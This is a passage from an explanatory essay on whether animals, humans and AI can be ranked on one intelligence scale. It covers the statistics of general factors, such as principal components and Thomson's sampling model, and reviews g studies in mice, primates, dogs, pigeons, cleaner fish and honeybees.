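# What animal cognition research shows about ranking minds on one capability scale

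## What a single scale of minds would require

Comparative psychology compares the mental abilities of different animals, including humans. One of its oldest questions is whether animals can be ranked by a single general level of intelligence, with chimpanzees above rats and rats above goldfish. Such a scale would help people forecast the progress of artificial intelligence. If animals, humans and machines were all on one axis, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ordering of minds, a forecaster could plot AI along it and estimate when it will pass the human level and by how much.

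The idea of a single scale is much older than psychology. Aristotle arranged nature on a ladder of increasing perfection, which later writers called the *scala naturae*, with plants near the bottom, "lower" animals below "higher" ones, and humans above them all. Darwin's theory did not support a ladder, but early comparative psychologists kept it and read it as a record of evolution. In 1878 John Bascom wrote the first American book on comparative psychology, subtitled *The Growth and Grades of Intelligence*. *The origin of the phrase comparative psychology* recounts that Bascom meant to trace intelligence in stages through the entire animal kingdom. Eighty years later Harry Harlow, an influential psychologist of learning, still expected animals' success on learning problems to roughly match their positions on a "phylogenetic scale".

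William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell made the best-known attack on the ladder in 1969. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, describes their argument and the work that provoked it. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had trained goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on two kinds of problem. In one, the correct choice switched repeatedly, to test whether the animal got better at following the switch. In the other, each choice brought a reward only some of the time. Bitterman classed the animals' behaviour as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles behaved like rats on spatial problems and like fish on visual ones. Bitterman concluded from this that new modes of adjustment appear earlier in spatial contexts "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

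Hodos and Campbell replied that there is no scale to ascend. Living species are the tips of branches on the evolutionary tree. Rats did not descend from goldfish; the two lineages have had the same time to evolve since their last common ancestor. A series running from goldfish to turtle, rat and monkey therefore does not represent successive stages of evolution.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't rule out ranking species. They can be ranked by body weight, for example, even though they all sit at the tips of the same evolutionary tree. Hodos and Campbell rejected the idea that a ranking of living species shows the order in which they evolved. Their critics tried to keep a ranking without that idea by appealing to anagenesis, progressive improvement that can occur separately in different lineages. Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, defended a ranking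 of animals by how flexible their behaviour is. Ethel Tobach and T. C. Schneirla had proposed five such levels, and Greenberg split the top one into primates without language, apes that use language, and humans. But researchers chose flexibility as the criterion, and others could choose a different one.

For the ranking to be more than the ranker's choice, Macphail reasoned, every lineage would have to add the same mental devices in the same order, each one depending on those before it. Of any two species, one would then have all the abilities of the other, and possibly more. Macphail did not assume that this had happened. In Macphail's judgement, experiments up to 1987 had not demonstrated any difference in intellect among nonhuman vertebrates, and human superiority came from a device for acquiring language. On that view the scale has two positions, one for humans and one for every other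 vertebrate.

Talk of a scale of intelligence usually bundles four claims, and evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence for the rest:

1. Scores on different tasks correlate.
2. One cause explains the correlation.
3. Species have an order from less to more intelligent.
4. Distances on the scale mean something, so that one can say how much further a human is from a chimpanzee than a chimpanzee is from a rat.

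Scores must correlate before a single cause can explain the correlation, but they can also correlate without sharing one cause. Distances between species are meaningful only if the species have an order, and an order alone doesn't make the distances meaningful. A correlation among the members of one species, whatever its cause, does not put different species in order.

### Order and distance

Suppose two animals, X and Y, perform two tasks. X scores 80 on the first and 40 on the second, while Y scores 50 and 60. If the tasks count equally, X leads on average, 60 to 55. If the second task counts three times as much as the first, Y leads, 57.5 to 50. They tie if the second counts one and a half times as much. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and the scores don't determine which weights are right.

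If mind X is better at one task and mind Y is better at another, their ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted. X wins if nearly all the weight goes to the first task, and Y wins if it goes to the second. Every set of positive weights gives the same winner only if one mind is at least as good as the other on every task and better on at least one. Ranking minds by this condition gives what mathematicians call a partial order, in which some pairs have a ranking and others have none. Macphail comes close to the same condition in allowing that one species is more intelligent than another if it can solve a wider range of problems. The mathematician Peter Saunders and the biologist Mae-Wan Ho, whom Greenberg quotes in defence of evolutionary progress, ranked organisms by their number of different types of components and claimed only a "practicable partial ordering of species", not a complete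 ranking.

If scores on ten tasks were unrelated, the chance that one of two animals would beat the other on all ten would be 1 in 512. Only then would the ranking be the same however the tasks were weighted. If species that do well on one task tend to do well on the rest, such pairs are more common, and the choice of weights matters less for the other pairs. A stronger correlation helps more, but only if it holds among the species being ranked.

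Measuring the distance between two minds is harder than ranking them. If the scores above are problems solved per hour, X averages 60 and Y averages 55. Measured in seconds per problem, the same performances give X 45 on the first task and 90 on the second, an average of 67.5. Y takes 72 and 60, an average of 66. Y is now ahead because the units changed, even though the tasks are still weighted equally. Such changes affect the size of the gap even more than the order. An animal is certain to stay ahead under all of them only if it does better on every task. To say that one gap is twice another, a researcher needs a reason to prefer one unit. Physics provides that reason for temperature, but a percentage score on a puzzle box does not provide one by itself.

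### What the first component summarises

A correlation, written r, is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. At 1, the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and at 0, knowing one score does not improve a straight-line prediction of the other. At 0.2, individuals who score one standard deviation above average on one task score, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation above average on the other. A battery is a set of different cognitive tasks that the same subjects take. When every pair of tasks in a battery is positively correlated, the pattern is called a positive manifold.

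The English psychologist Charles Spearman made the pattern famous in 1904. He measured how finely people could tell apart sounds, lights and weights, starting with the twenty-four oldest children of a village school in Berkshire, and compared the results with several estimates of intelligence, including examination ranks and teachers' ratings. To estimate "common sense", he asked the oldest child in the group to name the sharpest of her schoolmates, then the sharpest of the rest, and so on. In his table of school subjects and pitch discrimination, all the correlations are positive, ranging from 0.40 between music and pitch discrimination to 0.83 between classics and French.

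The first principal component summarizes such a table with one score per individual. Researchers first rescale the scores on each task to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these rescaled scores that varies most across individuals, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. A task's loading is how strongly the task is associated with the component, usually expressed as the correlation between the two.

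The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) uses cars as an example in *g, a Statistical Myth*. Two components account for 83% of the variance in ten measurements of different car models. The first has positive loadings for price, engine size, weight, wheelbase and most of the other measurements, and a negative loading for fuel economy. It essentially measures the car's size. This is a useful summary, but no one concludes from it that a hidden size factor causes cars to have larger engines and longer wheelbases.

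How much of the variance the first component takes depends on the correlations and, less obviously, on the number of tasks. Let all k tasks correlate with one another at the same r. The best weights are then equal, at 1/√k each, and the variance of the weighted sum is 1 + (k − 1)r. The total variance is k, so the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

When r is zero the share is 1/k, not zero. With three unrelated tasks the "leading" component still takes a third of the variance.

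| Number of tasks | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 28% | 44% | 60% |
| 11 | 9% | 18% | 36% | 55% |

A share of variance is close to useless unless the number of tasks is reported with it. Psychologists usually credit general intelligence with 40 to 50% of the variance in human test scores. Three tasks reach the bottom of that range with an average correlation of only 0.1, while eleven tasks, the number in one widely used IQ battery, need an average of 0.34.

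Real correlations are never all equal, and differences among them can only raise the share above what the formula gives for their average. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed four groups of AI models on four benchmarks. Three groups had average correlations of 0.72, 0.90 and 0.73 and shares of 79, 92 and 80%, in line with the formula. The fourth had an average of 0.43 and a share of 64%, above the 57% the formula gives.

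Factor analysis, the related method behind most claims about general intelligence, counts only the variance that tasks have in common. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, its single factor accounts for a share of exactly r, which falls to zero when the tasks are unrelated. Shares from the two methods are therefore not comparable. Even with this stricter method, when Shalizi generated random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average over a thousand runs.

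The component also supplies weights, but they don't solve the problem of X and Y, because they are just the weights that best separate the individuals in one sample on one battery. If the battery has four memory tasks and one social task, memory will dominate simply because more of the tasks measure it.

### One cause or many

Spearman explained the positive manifold by a common cause. He proposed that each test score is the sum of a general ability, which every test draws on to some degree, and an ability specific to that test. If so, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings on the general factor. Classics and French had loadings of 0.958 and 0.882, whose product is 0.845, close to the observed correlation of 0.83. Besides positive correlations, the model predicts that the entries in any two columns of the correlation table stand in a constant ratio, and Spearman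 took that pattern as proof of a general factor.

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the psychologist Godfrey Thomson produced the pattern with dice. He invented ten "tests", each scored as the total on some set of dice. Of 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test. The other 36 counted towards several, but none towards more than five, so there was no general factor. The correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use. For example, a test with 20 dice and a test with 21 that share 5 correlate at 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.244. Thomson and some students threw the 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. Spearman's criterion, which should equal 1 if there is a general factor, came to 1.04.

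Thomson had arranged those overlaps by hand, as came up in his exchange with Spearman. Later versions of the theory let each test draw its elements at random. If two tests each draw 200 of 1,000 independent elements of ability, they share 40 on average, and their expected correlation is 40/200, or 0.2. More generally, *A gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) derives an expected correlation of √(p₁p₂) for tests that draw shares p₁ and p₂ of the elements. With five tests that each draw 20%, the first component would account for 36% of the variance, even though only about one element in 3,000 enters all five.

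Shalizi simulated a larger version, with 1,000 people, eleven tests and 2,766 independent abilities. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and the data passed a standard statistical test for having a single factor. Only three of the abilities contributed to all eleven tests.

Tredoux objects that an element that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson has merely divided Spearman's factor into pieces. The algebra partly supports this, since a common cause with loadings √p₁ and √p₂ also predicts a correlation of √(p₁p₂). The dispute hardly matters to anyone who only wants a summary score, but it matters for the claim that there is one cause. A change in a common cause moves every score in proportion to its loading, whereas a change in one of several overlapping elements moves only the scores on tests that use it. A correlation table from a single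 round of testing cannot separate these cases, though an experiment that altered some part of the system might.

Mutualism is a different way to get the same table. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe abilities that start out independent and help one another to grow, as vocabulary helps reasoning and reasoning helps vocabulary. Their equation comes from ecology, where it describes populations that benefit from each other's presence:

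dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ its growth rate, Kᵢ the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ the strength of the boost it gets from ability j. When growth stops, each ability equals its own limit plus the boosts from the others. With two abilities, each boosted by one tenth of the other's level, x₁ = K₁ + 0.1x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.1x₁. If the two limits are uncorrelated and have equal variance across people, the final levels of the two abilities correlate at 0.198.

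So a correlation of about 0.2 between two tests can come from a common cause that accounts for a fifth of the variance in each, from each test drawing at random on a fifth of the same pool of elements, or from two abilities that each add a tenth of their own level to the other. The match also holds for more than two tests. According to van der Maas and colleagues, a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same table of correlations. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) likewise find a modern form of Thomson's model statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's.

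Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, descends from Thomson's idea. In this theory, a test draws on processes particular to its own domain (a class of related tasks, such as spatial memory) and on executive processes, such as keeping attention on a goal, that tests in many domains need. Tests share these executive processes often enough that all their scores correlate, even though the processes are not a single general ability.

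None of these accounts is generally accepted, and van der Maas and colleagues review the objections to each. After a century of work, researchers still don't agree on what the common cause is. Critics of sampling point to narrow tests with high loadings, and to brain damage that destroys one ability and spares the rest. One critic of mutualism argued that the general factor is already stable at age three, before abilities have had much time to strengthen one another, but van der Maas and Kan dispute the premise. Real IQ batteries also tend to fail strict tests for a single factor, which counts against the simplest form of Spearman's theory and, as Shalizi concedes, the simplest form of Thomson's. Thomson himself thought the mathematics left open whether general ability exists.

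Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the issue with thermometers and economic indices. A factor extracted from many mediocre thermometers is temperature, a real quantity that makes all the readings rise and fall. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but it causes none of them. Such an index can work well for ranking the cases it was built from, but it may be unreliable for a different kind of case, where the parts may be related differently.

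### From individuals to species

The general factor, g, is a statistical summary of what the task scores of individuals within one species have in common. It describes differences between those individuals, so a species whose members all had exactly the same abilities, however brilliant, would show no g. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* notes that people nevertheless commonly interpret g as a capacity at work inside each person.

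The species-level general factor, G, comes from the same calculation on a table where each row is a species and each entry is that species' average score on a task. Whether there is a g within species does not determine whether there is a G across them. Suppose that three species average 70 and 30, 50 and 50, and 30 and 70 on two tasks, and that within every species the individuals who do well on one task do well on the other. Each species then has a g, but the averages correlate at −1. If the averages are instead 30 and 30, 50 and 50, and 70 and 70, they correlate at +1, even if the two scores are unrelated among the members of each species.

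*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* observes that comparative psychologists now explicitly treat variation among species as a larger version of the variation in intelligence among people. That parallel needs its own evidence. The evolutionary tree that Hodos and Campbell insisted on also matters for the statistics. Close relatives may resemble each other because they inherited the same traits, so ten species of monkey are not ten independent observations.

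Any comparison between species also depends on measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group. If a score is a starting level plus a certain number of points for each unit of ability, invariance requires both the starting level and the points per unit to be the same in each group. For example, if each unit adds 5 points in two species, but fear of the apparatus lowers every score in the second species by 10, animals of equal ability will differ by 10 points, which looks like two units of ability. Correlations within the frightened species can't be used to detect this, because subtracting 10 from every score leaves them unchanged.

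If a score predicts a later outcome by the same equation in both groups, that does not show the test is unbiased. Shalizi, drawing on work by the psychometrician Roger Millsap, points out that if two groups really differ in the ability and an imperfect test measures it without bias, the prediction equations should generally differ, so identical equations are then a reason to suspect the test.

Fear alone can also produce a G. If wary species lose points on every task and bold species lose none, the species' average scores on different tasks will correlate positively, and the first component will rank the species by boldness even if all of them are equally able.

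## Many tests given to individuals of one species

Researchers look for a general factor in animals using the design of human intelligence testing. They give the same battery of tasks to a few dozen members of one species, correlate the scores on every pair of tasks, and extract the first component or factor. If all the tasks load positively on it and it explains a large share of the variance, they usually call it g. Testing one species at a time avoids most of the problems that arise when a fish and a monkey face the same apparatus, but it can't rank one species above another.

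Human IQ results are the standard of comparison for animal studies. IQ tests typically include 11 to 17 measures of abilities such as memory, arithmetic and spatial reasoning. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, say the general factor explains about half of the variance in human scores, while Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, say around 40%. With eleven tests, those shares mean average correlations between tests of about 0.45 and 0.34. John Carroll's survey of more than 460 data sets found the factor throughout, and Burkart and colleagues point out that it predicts school achievement, job performance and even survival better than narrower abilities do. An animal study that reports only a share of variance has matched the easiest part of the human result, without showing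 that its factor recurs across data sets or predicts life outcomes.

### Mice

Mice are the best-studied case. Louis Matzel and colleagues built a battery of five learning tasks: fear conditioning, acting in time to avoid something unpleasant, finding a way through a maze, telling odours apart, and navigating a pool of water. In 2003 they gave it to 56 mice, and the first component explained 38% of the variance. In a 2005 experiment with 21 mice, it explained 43%. Flaim and Blaisdell cite 38 to 43% for the group's work, but the full set of experiments Burkart and colleagues list ranges more widely, from 26% in one analysis of 26 mice to 44% in a sample of 27.

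Five unrelated tasks would give a share of 20%. By the same formula, a share of 38% across five tasks means the average correlation was at most (5 × 0.38 − 1)/4, or 0.225, because unequal correlations can only raise the share.

The 20% baseline is right only for a very large sample. Among 21 animals, the correlation between two unrelated tasks is typically about 0.2 above or below zero. The first component's weights are chosen to make the weighted sum vary as much as possible, so these chance correlations increase its share of the variance. With five unrelated tasks and 21 animals, the first component would account for about a third of the variance on average, so 43% from 21 mice is not very impressive on its own. The result from Matzel's largest sample is much firmer, at 38% in 241 mice, where chance would produce about 24%.

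Unlike the other work, the mouse research also included experiments on the factor. In one, the researchers gave 43 mice the battery plus 21 tests of things like balance, grip strength, swimming speed, exploration and stress. The general factor was unrelated to general activity, sensory and motor ability, or direct measures of fear, but mice that explored more scored higher. So the researchers exposed young mice to a dozen new environments, which made them explore more as adults but did not raise their general factor scores. Exploring more therefore probably does not make a mouse learn faster.

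Training working memory raised the scores, mostly by improving selective attention, and the effect shrank when the training demanded less attention. If practising one process improves learning in several unrelated tasks, the tasks share something real. Correlations alone can't provide this kind of evidence. The result fits process overlap theory, in which many tests draw on the same executive processes, although attention could also be a large part of a single general ability. In a separate sample of 26 mice, the factor also correlated with how efficiently the animals searched a complex maze and whether they could infer the meaning of a new item by exclusion.

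Charles Locurto's laboratory got less clear results. In 1998 Locurto and Scanlon gave two strains of mice five tasks that all involved escaping from water. When they scored the mice by time, the first component accounted for 61% of the variance in one strain and 55% in the other. When they scored the same mice on the same tasks by errors, the figures were 28% and 37%. Swimming speed may explain much of the difference, because a fast swimmer finishes every water maze sooner, whatever it has learned.

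In 2003 Locurto and colleagues tested 60 mice on six more varied tasks and three measures of activity and stress. The first component explained only 19.4% of the variance, and they concluded that there was no general factor. If each of the nine tests contributed one score, uncorrelated scores would give 11%, and the average correlation was at most 0.09. In 2006 they did find a factor using two new batteries, explaining 28 to 34% of the variance, but only after they removed the control measures.

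A researcher can fairly argue for removing stress measures, since nobody expects them to load on intelligence and including them lowers the share of variance the general factor explains. But a researcher who can decide this after seeing the data can change the answer from "no general factor" to "a general factor". Even so, researchers find a general factor in mice far more often than not. In a meta-analysis of mouse studies going back to the early twentieth century, the factor explained an average of 32.2% of the variance across 28 results.

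### Monkeys and chimpanzees

Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, on 11 tasks. In one task, the monkey watched food go behind barrier A five times and then behind barrier B, and had to look behind B. In another, it had to reach around a transparent barrier instead of straight at the food. Other tasks involved numbers, sounds, memory for hidden rewards, and grabbing a swinging raisin. The researchers could not measure performance on a fine numerical scale across so many tasks, so they ranked the monkeys on each one. They then fitted the ranks with a Bayesian model that allowed for missing scores, since some monkeys had not taken every task.

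Every task loaded positively on a general factor, from 0.25 for grabbing the raisin to 0.54 for the two-barrier task. The factor accounts for 13% of the variance, which is the average of the eleven squared loadings. The loadings imply an average correlation of 0.12 between tasks. To check that the model was not just fitting noise, Banerjee and colleagues compared pairs of monkeys on each task. The monkey with the higher estimated general ability did better in 64.5% of comparisons without ties, and only 2.4% of simulations with random scores produced a higher rate. So the monkeys probably do have a general factor, but it's much weaker than the human one. The researchers suspect that some of their tasks were unreliable.

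In 1997, Herndon and colleagues reported a much larger share, 48% across six tasks, in 30 rhesus macaques. But their monkeys ranged from young adults to animals of 29 and over, and scores on the factor declined steadily with age. If old monkeys do worse on every task, a sample of mixed ages will show a positive manifold even if monkeys of the same age show none.

The chimpanzee evidence conflicts. Herrmann and colleagues (2010) analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks, some about objects, space and quantities and others about social understanding. They fitted competing models and found that one factor was not enough for either group. They needed two factors for the chimpanzees, one spatial and one that mixed physical and social tasks, and three for the children (spatial, physical and social).

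The battery found no single factor in the children either, although humans are the one species in which nobody doubts the positive manifold. It might therefore have missed a single factor in chimpanzees too. Burkart and colleagues note that scores on some tasks barely varied, and that human IQ tests normally leave out social tasks. They concede that the social tasks can't fully explain the result, because the children's scores on the other tasks still split into two factors.

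Hopkins and colleagues (2014) then gave 13 tasks from almost the same battery to 99 other chimpanzees and did report a general factor. It was about 53% heritable and held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Part of the disagreement comes from the method. Herrmann's team tested whether one factor was enough, while Hopkins's team extracted the first unrotated component, which every data set has. That component explained 19% of the variance, compared with the 8% expected from 13 unrelated tasks. The average correlation between tasks was therefore at most 0.12, about the same as in the tamarins.

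### Dogs and pigeons

Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues tested 129 pet dogs from 33 breeds and many mixtures in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024), one of the larger studies. The seven tasks covered following a pointing hand, getting food out of a toy or a box, learning to offer new behaviour for a reward, holding eye contact, attention, and remembering where food was. The team discarded scores that varied too much between sessions, then set aside those that did not load on the first factor. That factor explained 30.0% of the variance in the five remaining scores, and 28.1% after the team removed the effect of age, so age accounts for little of its share. But setting aside the scores that did not fit necessarily raised that share.

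The five scores fell into two domains, problem solving and learning, which correlated at 0.47. Bognár and colleagues compared three models on data from 72 retested dogs. The best model had a common factor above the two domains. The other two were a model with a common factor and no domains, and one with two unrelated domains. They did not test a model with two correlated domains and no common factor. It would have fitted exactly as well as the best model, because with only two domains a common factor is just another way of describing their correlation.

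A separate, later test of 59 of the dogs is more persuasive. The dogs learned which of two positions held food, and then learned the reverse. Those with higher common scores needed fewer trials both times, with correlations of −0.42 and −0.34.

Flaim and Blaisdell trained 22 pigeons for an average of 84 days on four touchscreen tasks. The birds learned arbitrary pairs of pictures, adjusted to repeated switches in which of two colours was rewarded, remembered a colour over a delay of up to eight seconds, and pecked a lit circle as quickly as they could. The delay task gave two scores, one for how well a bird could tell the colours apart and one for how fast the memory faded.

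The correlations were not all positive. Halfway through training, the strongest was −0.49, between speed and one of the memory scores. An analysis of all five scores produced two components, which explained 36% and 32% of the variance, and each had some negative loadings. Without the speed task, all the scores loaded positively on a first component that explained 44 or 45% of the variance, and Flaim and Blaisdell interpreted this as evidence for something like g.

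The researchers dropped the speed task because they couldn't separate the time a pigeon takes to decide from the time it takes to move. The remaining evidence is still very weak. Four unrelated scores from about 17 birds would give a first component that explains about 40% of the variance on average. All four would load in the same direction one time in eight, because every pattern of signs is equally likely when the scores are unrelated. Two of the four scores also come from the same task, and learning picture pairs barely loads on the component.

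The table compares these results. For the dogs, it shows the first principal component, which accounts for a larger share of the variance than the factor does. The last column shows the highest average correlation compatible with each share, assuming the mouse and monkey studies used one score per test.

| Animals | Study | Subjects | Scores | Share of first component | Share if unrelated | Average correlation, at most |
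|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Matzel, 2003 | 56 | 5 | 38% | 20% | 0.23 |
| Mice | Locurto, 2003 | 60 | 9 | 19% | 11% | 0.09 |
| Macaques | Herndon, 1997 | 30 | 6 | 48% | 17% | 0.38 |
| Chimpanzees | Hopkins, 2014 | 99 | 13 | 19% | 8% | 0.12 |
| Dogs | Bognár and colleagues | 129 | 5 | 43% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Pigeons | Flaim and Blaisdell | 22 | 4 | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |

The shares differ by a factor of more than two, and much of the difference comes from the number of scores. For example, chimpanzees and Locurto's mice both have a share of 19%, but that is further above chance with 13 scores than with nine.

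### How strong is 0.185?

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, analyzed correlations between test scores directly instead of using component analysis. They pooled 555 correlations from studies of many species and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They called this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals, and warned that careless use of component analysis can produce spurious results.

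Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, replied by re-analyzing mostly the same studies. They dropped overlapping samples, added a study of guppies, and averaged the share of variance that each study's general factor explained. The average was about 30% across 12 species and 1,595 animals, though it mostly reflects mice, which make up 1,144 of the animals. They think a general factor is typical among animals and that Poirier's low average is most likely due to noisy tests.

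The two numbers sound like opposing findings, but they agree. Put r = 0.185 and six tasks into the formula:

(1 + 5 × 0.185)/6 = 0.32.

With six tasks, an average correlation of 0.185 gives a first component that explains 32% of the variance, compared with 17% if the tasks were unrelated. At the two ends of Poirier's interval, the share would be 24% and 41%. The same 0.185 gives 46% with three tasks, about the same as the human figure, and 26% with eleven.

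The disagreement is largely about what counts as strong. The average correlation is 0.185, about half of what human tests show, and the true value is very unlikely to be zero. But at that level, an animal's score on one task accounts for only about 3% of the variance in its score on another, so a single test is a poor basis for calling one mouse cleverer than another. The 30% figure sounds better partly because of a convention. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, for instance, describes g as a factor that explains more than 30% of the variance. Even if three tasks were completely unrelated, the first factor would explain at least a third of the variance.

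Woodley of Menie and colleagues have a good point about noise. If an animal's score on a test changes each time it takes the test, the test's correlation with any other test will be too low. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were 0.5, an observed 0.185 would become 0.37, in the human range. If both were 0.8, it would become only 0.23. Estimates of how general animal ability is therefore depend on how repeatable the tests are, which the re-analysis does not measure. It recommends looking at shares of variance instead of correlations, but the shares are calculated from the same correlations, so noise affects them too.

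Whether the cleaner fish in the title show a general factor depends on the method of analysis. The original researchers tested 69 of these small reef fish and found no general factor. With three tasks, the components explained similar shares of the variance (38.5%, 32.8% and 28.7%), and the number task loaded negatively on the first. Woodley of Menie and colleagues gave every task the same weight, took each fish's average rank, and correlated each task with that average. This made all the loadings positive, and the new factor explained 29.9% of the variance with three tasks and 19.3% with four.

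But each task is part of the average, so it will nearly always correlate positively with that average. By the same procedure, three unrelated tasks would give 33% and four would give 25%. The fish fell below both figures, so their scores correlated slightly negatively on average. The re-analysis advises caution because the factors were so small, but then reports that the share for the fish did not differ significantly from the 12-species average. Four unrelated tasks would have passed that test more easily.

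In the re-analysis, the general factor accounts for 65% of the variance in Australian magpies, 57% in guppies, 27% in mice and 19% in chimpanzees. These shares do not rank the species by intelligence, because they do not measure how well a species' members perform. The tests also differed between species. The guppies took three learning tasks, while the chimpanzees took thirteen varied ones.

### Three tasks and fifty bees

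In 2007 the psychologist Christopher Chabris, later a co-author of the tamarin study, proposed a "law of general intelligence". Under this law, measurements of cognitive ability tend to correlate positively across individuals. If the tests and the individuals are both diverse, the first component should therefore account for a substantial share of the variance. Chabris expected this to hold even in insects.

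Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, offered the first evidence of a general factor in an invertebrate. They re-analysed Finke and colleagues' data on two groups of bees, about 29 trained with colours and about 21 with odours. Each bee learned which of two stimuli came with sugar, then learned the reverse, and then learned that two stimuli each came with sugar when presented alone but not when presented together. A single factor accounted for 46.8% of the variance with colours and 52.3% with odours. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues compare these figures with 45.9% in a large meta-analysis of human tests.

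A one-factor model of three tasks has three loadings, and three tasks have exactly three correlations. The loadings can therefore reproduce the correlations perfectly, and no information is left over to test whether one factor is the right explanation. The loading of the first task, for example, is

λ₁ = √(r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃).

Any three positive correlations have such a solution, although it sometimes requires a loading above 1, which is impossible. With four tasks there would be six correlations but only four loadings, so the model could fail to fit. Spearman's constant ratios are a test of this kind and also need at least four tasks.

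The loadings suggest a simpler reading. With odours, the first task loads at 0.997, so the "general factor" is almost exactly the score on simple associative learning. With colours, it loads at 0.944. The other two tasks load at 0.60 and 0.46 with odours and at 0.56 and 0.45 with colours. Bees that are good at learning that a smell means sugar are also fairly good at the two tasks that build on this, but the tasks otherwise have very little in common. The similar pattern in the two groups counts in the study's favour, but it supports a claim about learning sugar signals, and three tasks of that kind are hardly the diverse battery that Chabris's law requires.

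The small numbers of bees and tasks weaken the result further. The loadings imply a correlation of about 0.28 between the second and third tasks in the odour group, and with 21 bees the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.6. Even when three tasks are unrelated, all of them load in the same direction on the first component a quarter of the time. Finke's team chose bees that were motivated to do the tasks, but Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that remaining differences in motivation could produce the positive correlations. They call for replication with more bees and more tasks.

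The law is hard to refute. If the correlations come out weak or negative, as in the cleaner fish and some of the pigeon scores, a defender can say that the battery was too narrow, the animals too similar or the tests too noisy. Any of these may be true. The law would be much more useful if it included the minimum share required for a given number of tasks.

### The case for general intelligence in mammals

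Burkart and colleagues make the most careful case that the statistical factor reflects general intelligence. They distinguish the factor from general intelligence in the ordinary sense, meaning reasoning and flexible behaviour, and ask whether it has the properties expected of such intelligence. They think it largely does in rodents. The mouse factor correlates with working memory, attention and performance on reasoning tasks, and is partly heritable. In rats, the factor correlates with brain weight. They claim less for primates because there are few studies, the great ape results are mixed, and hardly anyone has tried to validate the factor against other measures. They conclude that the evidence is consistent with general intelligence in mammals, and they propose tests that could show otherwise.

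Arden and Zietsch (2017) argue in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* that positive correlations between tests can have many causes, as Thomson had argued against Spearman using dice. They also object to ranking species on cognitive ability. Arden has done this kind of research herself, and found a general factor that explained 17% of the variance among 68 border collies. For most of the species covered here, correlations are the only evidence. Mice have also been studied in experiments that go beyond correlation, which is why the case for general intelligence is decent in mice. The case for "mammals" rests on mice, a few rats, and a handful of conflicting primate studies.

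It's also unclear whether the general factor is the same thing in different species. Flaim and Blaisdell point to simple associative learning, such as learning which of two pictures brings a reward. It loads on the general factor in mice and birds, but in an early study of children it was unrelated to IQ. Human associative tasks correlate with intelligence only when they are harder, for example when people must learn three responses to each word. Perhaps a task that is easy for a child is hard for a mouse that has never been tested. Or perhaps the mouse factor mostly reflects learning speed, and the human one mostly reflects reasoning. If so, "g" refers to different axes in mice and humans.

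## Whether the tests measure ability, in the laboratory and in the wild

A general factor is only as good as the test scores used to calculate it. If a mouse solves a maze quickly on Monday and slowly on Thursday, neither time is a good measure of its ability. If two tests of self-control rank the same monkeys in opposite orders, at least one of the tests measures something else. Researchers have only recently begun to check animal tests for these problems, and the results help explain why general factors in animals are weak and inconsistent.

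### How noisy tests hide a correlation

Repeatability, written R, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals. If R is 1, each animal gets the same score every time it takes the test. If R is 0, an animal that does well today is no more likely than the others to do well next week.

Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues (2018), in *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, collected 213 estimates of repeatability (R) from 44 studies of 25 species, from snails and insects to humans. When animals took the same task again, R averaged 0.15. It averaged 0.28 in analyses that adjusted for the order of testing and for the animals' age and sex. When animals took different tasks meant to measure the same ability, average R ranged from 0.20 to 0.27. The average for other kinds of behaviour, such as boldness, is 0.37.

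All these averages are reliably above zero, so animals do differ from one another in lasting ways. But at an R of 0.2, four fifths of the variation in single scores comes from something other than those lasting differences. When the team compared different tasks, the published estimates were also higher than those it computed from raw data, so the published estimates alone overstate repeatability. Most researchers don't test for repeatability. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a 2026 review of work on crows and their relatives, found only six papers that did, 13% of its sample.

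Turned round, the standard correction for noisy tests shows how low repeatability caps the correlation between two tasks:

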